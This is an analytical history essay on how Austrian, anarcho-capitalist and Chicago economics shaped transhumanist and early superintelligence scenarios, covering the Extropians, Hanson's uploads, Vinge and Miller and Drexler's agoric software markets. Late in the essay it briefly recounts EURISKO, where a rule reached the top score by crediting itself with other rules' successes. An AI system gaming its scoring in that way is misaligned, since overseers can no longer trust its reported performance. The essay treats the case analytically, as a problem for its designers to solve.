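# How free-market economic assumptions shaped early superintelligence scenarios

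## Which economic ideas and which AI scenarios are at issue?

A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Most detailed scenarios of how this might happen, and of who would hold power, earn wages and own property afterwards, came later. A small circle of transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits, worked out many of them in the 1990s and 2000s.

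Many in that circle, especially the mostly Californian group around *Extropy* magazine, also held strong views about markets. Some of their scenarios describe AIs that trade, compete for work or rely on private law, in terms familiar from free-market economics. How far the economics shaped the scenarios is harder to say, and it varies by scenario. "Free-market economics" covers several schools of thought whose founders disagreed with one another, and much of what free-market writers say about trade and prices also appears in introductory textbooks.

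### The scenarios

An upload, or "em", is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Its makers would scan that brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run a model of the network on a computer. The result would be a person, or at least a worker, that an owner could copy like any other program.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. It might take hours or decades. In a local takeoff, a single laboratory or machine becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined.

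The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which might be a machine, a state or a world government. In a multipolar scenario, many AIs, firms or states compete and none controls the rest.

Economists studied versions of the questions these scenarios raise long before anyone applied them to AI. They asked what happens to wages when workers become abundant, whether one organisation can do without the knowledge of all the others, and who enforces a contract when there is no state to do so.

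### The textbook core

Economists of very different politics share the core ideas of neoclassical economics. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, E. Roy Weintraub describes it as a metatheory, a set of shared understandings about how to build an economic theory. He lists three fundamental assumptions: people have rational preferences among outcomes; individuals maximise utility, meaning the satisfaction of those preferences, and firms maximise profits; and people act independently on the basis of full and relevant information. From these assumptions, economists derive the standard account in which a price moves until buy orders match sell orders. Textbooks also teach comparative advantage, the result that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

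That core does not determine how large a state should be. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, both socialists, gave prices a central place in their designs for a planned economy. Reasoning from supply and demand therefore does not by itself mean that a futurist has borrowed from the free-market right.

### The Austrian school

The Austrian tradition runs from Carl Menger in nineteenth-century Vienna through Ludwig von Mises to Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992). Mises argued around 1920 that a society with an extensive division of labour needs prices, because without them nobody can rationally calculate which use of a resource is worth more. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek recast the argument as one about knowledge.

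Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge is that no single mind ever holds all the facts needed to find the best use of a society's resources. If one did, he reasoned, finding that use would be a problem of pure logic. But the facts exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people. For example, one shipper knows which tramp steamers are sailing half empty, and one manager knows of a machine standing idle. Officials cannot collect such facts as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision.

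Hayek illustrated the solution with tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers use less tin and turn to substitutes, whose prices also rise, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes. Hardly anyone involved knows the original cause. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network in which each producer watches a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials.

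Nobody designed this arrangement. Hayek used the term "spontaneous order" for undesigned order that arises from people following rules, and he thought language was another example.

Hayek made some concessions that bear on machines. He allowed that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same outcome as the market, though it would need to attach something like a price to each resource or else solve the whole problem again after every small change. He also granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge. His case against central planning depends on how much of the important knowledge is local and fleeting, and on how often circumstances change. By this reasoning, greater intelligence does not help a planner who lacks the facts, and Hayek did not believe a planner could easily gather them all.

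One can accept Hayek's economics without accepting his politics, which included opposition to wage floors, collective bargaining and most public spending. In a 2017 article for the policy site VoxEU, Bowles, Kirman and Sethi admire his account of prices as messages but deny that free-market policy follows from it. They argue that when the price of an asset rises, onlookers may infer that informed buyers know something, so they buy and hoard the asset too, which raises the price further and draws in more buyers. Although each person responds sensibly to the price, together they can drive it far from what scarcity would justify.

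### Anarcho-capitalism

Anarcho-capitalists hold that markets can supply everything the state does, including law and protection. Hayek wanted a small government; they want none.

One route to this view starts from self-ownership. Zwolinski (2026), in *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism*, defines it as each individual's exclusive moral right over his or her own body. Zwolinski writes that the American economist Murray Rothbard did perhaps more than any other thinker to make the idea central to libertarian thought. Rothbard's *For a New Liberty*, first published in 1973, adds a second axiom, the right to "homestead", which gives ownership of an unused natural resource to whoever first transforms it by labour. For example, a man who clears unused land and grows wheat on it owns the farm. Rothbard derived the rest of his system, including his claim that taxation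 is unjust, from these two rights.

David Friedman, the son of the Chicago economist Milton Friedman, put more weight on incentives. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, first published in 1973, Friedman (1989) imagines a burglary in a society without government police. A man comes home to find his television missing. His protection agency, which he pays as others pay an insurer, identifies the thief from a camera in the living room and demands the set back. The thief calls his own agency. The two firms could fight, but fighting is expensive, and a rival with lower costs would take their customers, so they go to a private arbitrator and abide by the verdict. Friedman expected that in practice agencies would agree on arbitrators in advance, and that courts would compete for business by offering laws that customers wished to live under. Rothbard described a similar arrangement in *For a New Liberty*,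 with insurance companies as the most likely providers of police. Both also cited historical precedents. The legal scholar Tom W. Bell notes in *Privately Produced Law* that Friedman's favourite was medieval Iceland, while Rothbard cited a thousand years of Celtic Irish law.

Friedman took seriously the objection that the agencies might find theft more profitable than business, combine and become a government. Much of his reply to such worries is that war between agencies would ruin both sides and that an outlaw agency would face all the others at once. That reply assumes that no agency is strong enough to defeat the rest without heavy losses. The assumption is reasonable for firms that employ guards and detectives, but it needs separate support where one party might be vastly more capable than all the others.

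### The Chicago school

Economists at the University of Chicago became known for price theory, the analysis of how people respond to prices and constraints, and for applying it well beyond ordinary markets. They treated people as maximisers, who weigh costs against benefits and choose the best option available.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Gary Becker (1992) recalls driving late to a student's examination and having to choose between a paid car park and an illegal space on the street. He estimated the chance of a ticket, in effect multiplied it by the fine, and compared the result with the car park's fee. With invented figures, a one-in-ten chance of a $20 fine costs $2 on average, which is less than a $3 fee. Becker parked on the street, and went on to analyse crime in the same terms. He insisted that the approach is a method of analysis and does not assume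 that people are selfish. Because a maximiser may care about anything, the method is easy to apply to agents with unfamiliar goals.

The school's best-known argument about property rights comes from Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which imagines a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbouring farm. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys three more tons of crop, worth $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he will keep the third steer only if it brings him more than the $3 he must pay. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so he will again keep it only if it brings him more than $3. The herd is the same size either way. The legal rule changes which man is richer and gives them a starting point for their bargain.

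Coase said his result holds if bargaining and the rest of the pricing system cost nothing, but he did not claim that this is usually the case.

Friedman's protection agencies bargain over law in the same way. In one of his examples, two agencies must agree on whether a shared court will impose the death penalty. The first agency's customers value having it at $20,000 a year, and the second agency's customers value avoiding it at $40,000. The second agency pays the first $30,000 to accept a court without the death penalty, and each adjusts its fees so that both agencies and both sets of customers benefit. The content of the law then depends on what people will pay for, rather than on axioms like Rothbard's.

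### Where the schools disagree

Hayek's main objection to mainstream theory was to its model of perfect competition, in which many small sellers offer an identical good, entry is free and everyone knows the relevant facts. Chicago economists relied on this model. Coase assumed perfect competition in the cattle industry when he concluded that resources would go to their best uses, and George Stigler, who named the Coase theorem in 1966, stated it as a result about perfect competition.

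Hayek argued that the model left out competition itself. His 1946 lecture *The Meaning of Competition*, which the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) reprinted in 2016, lists ways sellers try to win customers, such as advertising, undercutting rivals and improving the product, and points out that the model excludes them all. Customers do not know beforehand which grocer or doctor will serve them best, and they find out because grocers and doctors compete for their business. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, adds that if anybody knew all the data that economists take as given, competition would be a wasteful way of adjusting to them.

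The division is less clear-cut than these passages suggest. In *Hayek's Implicit Economics*, Vaughn (1999) finds that Austrians from Menger onwards have wanted to explain processes but hesitated to do so without some notion of equilibrium to ground the analysis. Hayek called equilibrium analysis a useful preliminary.

The disagreement still matters for AI. The prediction that copied workers would bid their pay down to the cost of running them rests on an equilibrium argument of the kind Hayek distrusted as a guide to real markets. Doubting that one project could replace the skill and information spread across the world economy is much closer to Hayek's view. Anyone who makes both arguments needs a reason for assuming full information in the first and scattered information in the second.

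### Three tests of influence

A resemblance between an economic idea and an AI scenario is weak evidence that the idea shaped the scenario, since two people can arrive at the same thought separately. Three tests give stronger evidence.

One test of whether an economic idea influenced a later work is whether there is a record of the transmission, such as a citation, acknowledgement or letter. David Friedman dedicated *The Machinery of Freedom* to Milton Friedman, Hayek and the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, from whom he had learned. *Hayek and the Machines* (Caton, 2025) reports that Mark Miller and Eric Drexler drew on Hayek in 1988 when they designed markets in which programs compete for computing resources. It also describes scholars who noticed how closely Hayek's social theory resembles computation and treated the resemblance as a fortunate coincidence. Such a resemblance fails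 the test, although a missing citation does not prove that an author never read the earlier work.

One way to test whether a scenario depends on a free-market assumption is to remove the assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. Coase's example of a cattle-raiser and a farmer shows how this works. Suppose a third steer adds $2 to the cattle-raiser's profit but destroys $3 of the farmer's crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, he gives up the steer. If he is not liable and bargaining costs nothing, the farmer pays him between $2 and $3 to give it up. But the deal is worth only $1 to the two men together, so if bargaining costs more than $1, they won't make the deal and the steer stays. The legal rule then determines the size of the herd, so the conclusion that the herd is the same size under either rule depends on free bargaining. If a scenario's conclusion stays the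 same without its free-market assumption, the author may have taken little from the economists beyond their vocabulary.

*Were other assumptions available at the time?* When Coase wrote, most economists followed A. C. Pigou and would have made a smoky factory liable for its damage, taxed it or kept it out of residential districts. If a later author passes over these well-known remedies and leaves such harms to private bargaining, that is some evidence of a free-market leaning. The evidence is weaker if the author weighed the alternatives and gave reasons for rejecting them. An assumption that economists of every persuasion shared is almost no evidence of an author's politics, even if free-market readers liked it.

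## How did free-market economics reach the transhumanists?

The founders of *Extropy* magazine brought free-market ideas to the transhumanists. Max More, then called Max O'Connor, studied philosophy and political economy at Oxford before moving to the University of Southern California for a doctorate. There he met another graduate student, Tom Bell, and in 1988 they launched the magazine, named after a word for the opposite of entropy. James Hughes, a transhumanist who criticized the Extropians' politics, reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) that More and Bell listed libertarian politics in the first issue as a topic they would promote.

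The magazine continued to cover economics alongside cryonics, neural networks and nanotechnology. According to Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page that lists the contents, the sixth issue had a review of David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*. The economist Julian Simon, who argued that markets and human ingenuity overcome resource shortages, wrote for two later issues. In the fifteenth issue, More discussed Hayek's proposal to end state control of money.

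### *Order Without Orderers*

The seventh issue, from early 1991, contained the group's fullest statement of its social theory. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) told his fellow transhumanists that their plans would need limits, and proposed respect for spontaneous order as one of them. He took from Hayek the contrast between spontaneous orders and constructed ones, such as a car or the legal structure of a company. More thought both were useful, but he argued that a constructed order can be no more complex than its designers can understand and control, a limit that spontaneous orders don't have. He therefore wanted societies to form spontaneously, with many smaller constructed orders inside them.

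In More's account, the rules that sustain a market are private property rights, which he derived from self-ownership. Rothbard started from the same premise, but More's bibliography contains nothing by Rothbard. It does include Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, another possible source of the idea. More left open whether protecting property requires a state, and in a footnote he referred readers to Bell and David Friedman for the argument that it does not.

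He follows Hayek in arguing against central planning, and emphasises tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. An entrepreneur may be unable to explain to an official how she deals with her customers, but the prices she charges reflect that knowledge.

Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the facts could conceivably match the market. More went further, writing that planners could not coordinate all the incoming information however much computing power they had. His evidence was that governments keep revising their figures for output and employment, and that the economy has moved on by the time they publish them. This is good evidence of the limits of statistical offices, but it applies only weakly to a machine that could follow transactions as they happened. More's premise that a design can only be as complex as its designer can grasp also counts against his conclusion,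 because it suggests that a far greater mind could design far more, a possibility he did not address.

Max More thought that socialists and theists make the same mistake. In his view, theists cannot see how galaxies and minds could arise without a creator, and socialists cannot see how an economy could serve people's purposes unless somebody wise directs it. He suggested this might explain why so many Extropians were both atheists and free marketeers. The comparison supports the claim that complex order can arise without a designer, but it gives no reason to expect that the order will be good for those who live in it, since natural selection also produces parasites.

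More also applied the idea to artificial minds. The brain has no central processor, and an artificial neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, without a programmer writing out the rules. He preferred such networks to classical AI, whose formal rules reminded him of neoclassical economics. He expected builders of larger systems to coordinate the parts with agoric principles, under which pieces of software own resources and trade them at prices. His expectation that a large AI would benefit from internal markets depended on his economics, but his preference for neural networks did not, because, as he pointed out, they were better at recognising patterns.

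More's transhumanism strengthened one part of his economics. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had found in computer tournaments that players gain more from cooperating when they expect to meet again. More reasoned that people who expected to live for centuries would have more to lose from fraud and violence. Computer networks would also let anyone look up a stranger's past, so people could boycott a cheat even after he moved to another town. If More was right, a society of long-lived people would need less policing than ours.

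### Bell's case for private law

Bell's *Privately Produced Law*, in the same issue, addressed the question More had left open. Writing just after the revolutions in Eastern Europe, Bell asked why reformers who wanted to privatise farms and steel mills should not privatise the law too. He took from Hayek the view that rules of conduct evolved before courts or written codes, because groups could hold together only if their members mostly refrained from violence, theft and deceit.

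One of Bell's main examples was Anglo-Saxon England, where groups of ten to twelve kinsmen or neighbours guaranteed one another's behaviour. If a court found a member guilty, the group paid his fine, so the others had reason to watch him and to expel him if he kept offending. Expulsion was a severe penalty, since nobody would deal with a man who had no group.

Bell also described how that system ended. Kings began by charging a fee to force powerful defendants into court, and King Alfred later claimed a payment from anyone guilty of assault. Over the following centuries, royal courts won most of the business because taxes let them undercut their rivals and kings could use more force than anyone else. Bell told the story as an indictment of the state, but it also counts against his proposal, because the competing systems survived only until one competitor became strong enough to absorb most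 of the others.

Members of the Extropians mailing list, which started in August 1991, debated private law at length. They even tried running several competing legal codes as an experiment, without much success, according to the *Cyphernomicon*, a set of notes by the cryptography activist Tim May. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, argued in a message that such a system need not produce a libertarian society, a conclusion many libertarians would dislike. If a large majority despises some libertarian principle, living under it may cost more than its supporters can pay (Finney 1997). Friedman used the same reasoning about the death penalty.

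### From "spontaneous order" to "open society"

More wrote the Extropian Principles, a short statement of what members had in common, and revised it through the 1990s. The Principles did not originally include Hayek's term "Spontaneous Order". In an exchange that More (1996) posted to the list, Finney noted that an early message about the Principles had "Cooperative Diversity" in its place. "Spontaneous Order" was included by August 1992, in version 2.01 of More (1992), *The Extropian Principles*.

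The economics is most explicit in version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), dated January of that year. The fifth principle begins, "Supporting decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes." More wrote that the free market embodies spontaneous order, though no pure free market yet exists. He also held that humanity was moving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which autonomous agents share power and the economy coordinates their plans. The agents he described were people, including people who had enhanced themselves, though a reader could take them for many competing AIs.

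Subscribers questioned the principle of spontaneous order that summer. Forste (1996) traced the term mostly to Hayek and quoted another member, Sarah Marr, who doubted that every spontaneous order fits the Extropian ideal. Max More answered that the definition doesn't require an order to be desirable. Finney repeated a harder objection someone had made on the list, that in a sense everything that happens without a miracle is spontaneous, so governments might count as spontaneous orders too. More replied that governments may result from such a process without being examples of it, because he could not identify rules behind their growth comparable to property rights and prices. He conceded that a spontaneous process can produce results hostile to spontaneous order. This matters for any scenario that begins with competition, because it means competition can end in a monopoly of power.

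More considered replacing the principle with one called "Self-Ownership", but in October 1998 he dropped markets from the fundamentals altogether. He explained in a message to the list (More, 1998) that he still thought markets of some kind were usually the best way to organise things, and expected this to remain true for quite a while, but no longer wanted to make that belief essential. One member, J. Maxwell Legg, had proposed an economy that allocated goods without money, and More wanted the Principles to be compatible with it. He ruled out only systems that suppress experiment and dissent: "A Stalinist transhumanism is *not* compatible with the Extropian Principles."

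Ten days later, More (1998) announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order". The new principle favours free speech, experiment, the rule of law and decentralised power, and prefers "bargaining over battling, and exchange over compulsion." More also made smaller changes throughout *The Extropian Principles* (1998). Version 3.0 credits "an effective economic system" with encouraging conservation and innovation, where version 2.6 had credited "the market price system". He also changed "market-mediated" environmentalism to "non-coercive" environmentalism.

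More kept his objection to rule by experts but qualified it. In version 2.6 he wrote that no group of experts could understand and control an economy and society. In version 3.0 he described the society as "composed of other individuals like themselves". Read literally, the later wording leaves open whether a mind far above the human level could understand and control a human society. More did not say whether he intended this.

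### The people around Hanson's upload paper

In *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy*, Robin Hanson (1994) argued that cheap copying of uploads would drive wages down. His acknowledgements partly show who was talking to whom. He thanked twelve people for comments on drafts and another ten for earlier discussions, many of them on the Extropians list. Several of these people, including Ralph Merkle and J. Storrs Hall, also wrote for *Extropy*. The table shows eight of the twenty-two.

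| Person | Known for | Part in Hanson's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Max More | Editing *Extropy* | Commented on a draft |
| Nick Szabo | "Smart contracts", agreements that software carries out | Commented on a draft |
| Hal Finney | Writing on electronic cash and privacy | Commented on a draft |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics, and predictions that robots would succeed humans | Commented on a draft |
| Vernor Vinge | Science fiction, and the idea of a technological Singularity | Commented on a draft |
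| David Friedman | Anarcho-capitalist theory | Took part in earlier discussions |
| Tim May | Promoting cryptography as a defence against the state | Took part in earlier discussions |
| Mark Miller | Agoric systems, with Eric Drexler | Took part in earlier discussions |

The list proves that these people were in contact, but Hanson did not record which ideas came from whom. His references are also evidence against anarcho-capitalist influence. They include no work by Hayek, Rothbard or either Friedman. He cited Julian Simon for the claim that knowledge grows with population, and an article in the *American Economic Review*, a mainstream journal, for the evolution of preferences. Someone could have assembled the same economics from those sources without ever having heard of private protection agencies.

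Friedman had other links to the circle. In a message to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted to protect privacy with encryption, May wrote that Friedman had attended one of their meetings and that he and Friedman expected to have dinner. May thought that strong encryption made many of the abstract ideas in *The Machinery of Freedom* achievable, presumably because people could then make contracts and payments that a state could not see. He added that Vinge believed this too.

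### Vinge's stateless futures

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, and his 1993 essay made "the Singularity" the usual name for the upheaval that superhuman AI would bring. His novella *The Ungoverned* (1985) is set in a future Kansas with no government, where people buy protection from private police companies. The army of the Republic of New Mexico invades it. The Libertarian Futurist Society, in *Smart self-defense in an anarcho-capitalist society*, likens this social order to those Rothbard and David Friedman proposed. More put the story on the reading list of the 1996 Principles.

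In an August 2025 speech, *Celebrating the 45th Prometheus Awards*, the economist Friedman said that Vinge had modelled the stateless society on Friedman's ideas. The claim is credible because the two were friends and the society closely resembles those ideas, but it is Friedman's own account, given forty years after the story appeared and after Vinge had died. Vinge's own remarks are more general. Reason's *Inside Vernor Vinge's FBI File* (2025) quotes him as saying in 2007 that people are more diverse, resourceful and even coordinated than any government, and that free markets already have this power. This is close to Hayek's thought, but Vinge named neither Hayek nor Friedman in the remark.

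Ideas also passed from fiction into economics. Friedman recalled in the same speech that he once believed markets needed a government to supply the law. Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* describes a society that produces its own law, and Friedman could find no inconsistency in it. He treated it as a counterexample and began to work out how such a society might function in something closer to the real world. Vinge's story later helped him see things he had missed about his own proposal, such as how people living under it might see the world. A fictional society can show that an idea is coherent, but it is much weaker evidence that real people would behave as its characters do.

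Vinge put the stateless society and the Singularity in the same history in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Its detective, Wil Brierson, also appears in *The Ungoverned*. He and a few hundred others have travelled into the far future inside stasis fields, where time stops, and they emerge to find that the rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century. Some of them suspect that accelerating technology carried everyone else beyond human form. That part of the plot depends little on the economics, because technology could also accelerate and humanity vanish in a world of ordinary states.

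Anarcho-capitalism matters more to what happens among the survivors. Those who left last own machines so advanced that the others could not resist them, and they are the suspects in a murder that Brierson has to investigate. Friedman's protection agencies stay at peace because they are roughly equal in force, but Vinge's survivors have no such balance, and the weaker ones depend on the goodwill of the stronger.

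### Why the Chicago trail is thin

Hayek's influence is easy to document. In 1991, More listed seven of Hayek's essays in a bibliography that also included work by other Austrian economists, such as Ludwig Lachmann. The bibliography has one book by Milton Friedman, *Free to Choose*, which More cited only for the harm he believed the US Food and Drug Administration did by restricting drugs. The reading list in the 1996 Principles includes David Friedman, Julian Simon and Ayn Rand, but not Milton Friedman or Coase.

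Bell was a student at the University of Chicago Law School when his essay appeared, but this connection to free-market economics may be less direct than it looks. He cited William Landes and Richard Posner, who applied economics to law, as the most sophisticated critics of his position. They argued that private judges rely on state courts to enforce their decisions and produce too few precedents. Bell sided with the economist Bruce Benson, who drew on the history of merchants' courts to reply to them.

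Coase's influence is similarly hard to establish. In 1991 More wrote that consistent private property rights should make polluters bear the costs they impose on others, and he told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that privatising natural resources might help the environment. Both remarks resemble Coase's approach to harm, but More's bibliography does not mention Coase, and Coase's argument does not imply that private ownership always solves the problem. A book by Coase appears beside Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* on the reading list that Hughes reproduces from version 3.0 of the Principles, but by then More had already removed markets from the fundamentals.

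David Friedman is the person most likely to have introduced transhumanists to Chicago methods. He wrote a textbook on price theory and defended private law by asking what people would pay for. Anyone who learned to analyse law from his book *The Machinery of Freedom* learned that style of reasoning, even if they had never read a Chicago economist. This route is plausible, but a citation to David Friedman is not by itself evidence that a writer was influenced by his father, Becker or Coase.

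### Transhumanists who were not libertarians

Not everyone in the circle shared these views. Hughes reports a poll of the Extropians list in early 2002 in which 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15% chose other political visions, most of which involved a minimal state. The remaining respondents, more than a quarter, had different politics, even on the list where free-market ideas were strongest. Anders Sandberg, who founded a Swedish transhumanist group, had written in 1994 that transhumanism was not tied to any one political position and that people attached it to whatever they already believed. He thought the libertarian version had spread furthest online because its supporters were better organised.

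Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 as a broader alternative. Bostrom, Pearce, Sandberg and Kathryn Aegis, whom Hughes describes as a feminist, had the most influence on its founding documents. Leading Extropians, including More, also contributed. In its declaration, the association says transhumanism "does not support any particular party, politician or political platform". It also calls for a social order that can carry out responsible decisions, and warns that advanced technology could lead to human extinction.

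The accompanying FAQ, from 1999, treats markets as one option among several. It predicts that new technologies will become cheaper and reach poorer people over time, a common argument among free-market writers. But it also raises the possibility that enhanced intelligence might at first go only to the rich, who would use it to become richer still. If a society found that unacceptable, the FAQ suggests, it could respond with taxes and free public services, including publicly funded genetic enhancement. It also suggests that stable democratic traditions and constitutions, and extending the rule of law between nations, could help ensure that posthumans treat ordinary humans well.

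## Can AI programs be governed as traders with property?

In 1988, the year More and Bell launched *Extropy*, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler published three papers proposing that computer programs should own resources and sell services to one another. They called such software an "agoric system", from the Greek word for marketplace. Miller worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Drexler, at MIT's AI laboratory, had already written *Engines of Creation*, a book about nanotechnology.

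Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988) argues that an operating system applying the same fixed rules across a network would waste much of the machines' capacity. Computers were joining into networks of very different machines, and knowledge of which tasks were urgent was scattered among thousands of programmers. The paper draws openly on economics. Several sections open with quotations from Hayek, and it also quotes Adam Smith and Coase.

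### Property as a wall around code

The design starts from encapsulation, meaning that one program cannot read or alter the inside of another and can only send it messages. Programmers had adopted encapsulation because large programs kept failing when one part changed data that another part relied on. Miller and Drexler compared this to Hayek's account of property, in which people can plan because they know what the law bars others from touching. They concluded that computer science had "reinvented the notion of property rights".

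They wanted to extend this protection to processor time and memory. Many operating systems let programs take turns. If ten programs share a processor, each gets a tenth of the time, but a program that starts nine copies of itself gets ten of every nineteen turns. Under the agoric design, it would have to buy the extra turns from their owner.

Miller and Drexler wrote that there was no moral argument for giving simple programs freedom or dignity. In their view, programs should own things only because the system would then work better for its human users. Rothbard, by contrast, based his defence of property on a moral right of self-ownership.

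### Paying for time and space

In an agoric system, machine owners charge programs for the resources they use. Programs pass these costs on to whoever they serve, and may add a royalty for their authors. The human user pays the final bill. If the user also owns the machine, the money circulates, but the prices still show which uses are worth their cost.

Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering* (1988) proposes a way to auction processor time. In an ordinary auction, a program that is not running cannot raise its bid, and it cannot run until it wins. The paper therefore makes bids rise automatically. A program that starts with a bid *b* and chooses a rate of increase *r* has a bid of *b* + *rt* after waiting for a time *t*.

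Suppose one program bids a fixed 6 cents for the next slice of time, and another starts at 2 cents and raises its bid by 1 cent a second. After five seconds the second program's bid is 7 cents, so it wins and pays 6 cents, the next-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid does not set the price, a program gains nothing by guessing its rivals' bids and can bid what the time is worth to it. A program that keeps raising its bid will eventually get a turn, as long as it has enough money and the market price stays within some limit.

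Programs pay a landlord rent for storage, and the landlord deletes any that cannot pay. A program in constant use can cover the rent from its fees, and one that clients rarely use but want to keep available can charge them a retainer. This system replaces "garbage collection", the routine that clears out data no longer in use. It also handles a case that defeats some conventional methods, in which useless programs on several companies' machines are never deleted because they refer to one another in a ring. Since no money enters the ring from outside, the programs eventually run out of rent money and are deleted.

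Prices give each program the information it needs about the others. Under a rule in *Markets and Computation*, a program stores an answer if the rent for storage is less than the rate of requests multiplied by the cost of recomputing the answer. With five requests an hour and a cost of 2 cents each time, storage is worth up to 10 cents an hour. If memory becomes scarce and the rent rises to 12 cents, the program discards the answer and frees the space. As in Hayek's example of the tin market, the program needs no information about who wants the space or why.

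Following Coase's earlier work on firms, Miller and Drexler argued that bargaining and accounting have costs, which can exceed the gains from small transactions. They therefore did not want every instruction to have a price. Small programs would group into "firms" that worked by command internally, creating "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

### One purchase from start to finish

A program may need a lookup table, which stores entries under keys as a telephone directory stores numbers under names. Some designs are fast but use a lot of memory, while others are slower and more compact. A programmer normally chooses one and writes it into the code.

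In *Markets and Computation*, a program that needs a lookup table sends a request to a specialist agent. The request might specify that the program will look up entries in random order. The agent supplies a trial table that records how the program uses it, then switches to whichever design suits that pattern at current prices. The table pays rent for its space and buys processor time to answer requests. It charges the program enough to cover both, plus a royalty, and a bank confirms to the table that the money has arrived.

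The arrangement can change while the program runs. If memory becomes expensive relative to processing, the agent can switch to a more compact table. Someone who invents a better design can pay agents to test it, so the program may come to use a table that did not exist when it started.

The program also needs some reason to trust the agent. Miller and Drexler proposed reputation services that would buy anonymously, like restaurant critics, and sell their findings. A newcomer without a record could post a cash bond, which it would lose if its work was bad. Both methods assume that somebody can tell good work from bad.

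Engineers have built parts of this scheme. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a working market for idle time on a network of workstations. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has auctioned long-term computing quotas. Users bid for bundles of resources, and the auction sets uniform prices. Both systems trade machine capacity, which is the least ambitious part of the 1988 plan. Miller later became chief scientist of Agoric, a company that presents the three papers and his later work on smart contracts as foundational.

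### Why markets and not food chains?

The more ambitious part was to have software evolve. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) asked which rules would make a population of competing programs useful to people. It relied on the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a different strategy cannot displace once nearly everyone follows it.

Miller and Drexler took Axelrod's computer tournament as their model. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In their own simulation, cheats who always defected flourished while there were naive cooperators to exploit. Once these became scarce, the cheats died out and "tit for tat" took over. This strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Miller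 and Drexler described the winning type as "nice and retaliatory".

They then compared nature with an idealised market. An animal gets food by eating other organisms. Its prey gains nothing and resists, so predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armour. Plants are in a similar race. Trees build huge trunks only to avoid one another's shade, when they could all have stayed as low as moss if they had cooperated.

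In the market, nobody can take anything by force. To get something from its owner, a program must offer something the owner values more, so both have a reason to find each other and make the deal easy. Sellers in the same trade still compete, but by trying to serve buyers better. Miller and Drexler argued that the stable strategy is to be "productive and wary": buyers check what they get, which makes honesty profitable.

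The argument depends on property boundaries that no program can break, exchange that is always voluntary, money that traders cannot forge, and trademarks that they cannot copy. In software these rules could work like laws of physics. Miller and Drexler wrote that encapsulation prevents force absolutely, so nobody need ask who will watch the watchers. The operating system makes fighting impossible, which is a stronger guarantee than in David Friedman's account, where protection agencies keep the peace because fighting is expensive. But the guarantee lasts only as long as no program can find a flaw in the system that enforces it.

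The comparison is also less even than it looks, because it sets real nature beside an ideal market from which the authors have already removed force. They acknowledged that people built courts, banks and trademarks while living under nature's rules. The argument shows what secure property can do once somebody has provided it, but not that competition will provide it.

### The direct market

Miller and Drexler thought a software market could improve on the human one. In an ordinary economy, a good way of running a business cannot own the money it earns, and it spreads when other people imitate it, usually imperfectly. In what Miller and Drexler called a "direct market", a successful program would keep its earnings, buy more processing power and make slightly varied copies of itself. Programs that wrote better programs would receive a share of what their creations earned.

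Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an existing AI system, showed why money mattered. It evolved rules of thumb and gave more processing time to those it scored as interesting. One rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as the creator of every other rule that scored well. Lenat dealt with such parasites by preventing some of the judging rules from evolving, which also stopped those rules from improving. Miller and Drexler instead proposed a currency that programs could not create. Two parasites could not get richer by paying each other, so they would need an outside customer.

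People would guide this evolution by deciding what to pay for, so the scheme depends on people remaining the main source of money. Miller and Drexler conceded that the process would resemble "social darwinism" more than human societies do. They thought this was acceptable because the participants "are not people (or even animate)" and bankruptcy would not hurt them. The rules would need a different defence if the bankrupt program were an upload.

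### What property leaves unsolved

Miller and Drexler listed the problems that would remain even if property rights could not be violated: fraud, monopoly, booms and slumps, and the undersupply of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. A computer can block theft with a simple local rule, but somebody must decide what counts as an industry and which practices are anti-competitive before it can block monopoly.

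They called it controversial whether markets or governments cause monopolies and depressions, and cited Keynes alongside Hayek, Milton Friedman and David Friedman. They suggested building computational markets without safeguards against these problems and observing what happened.

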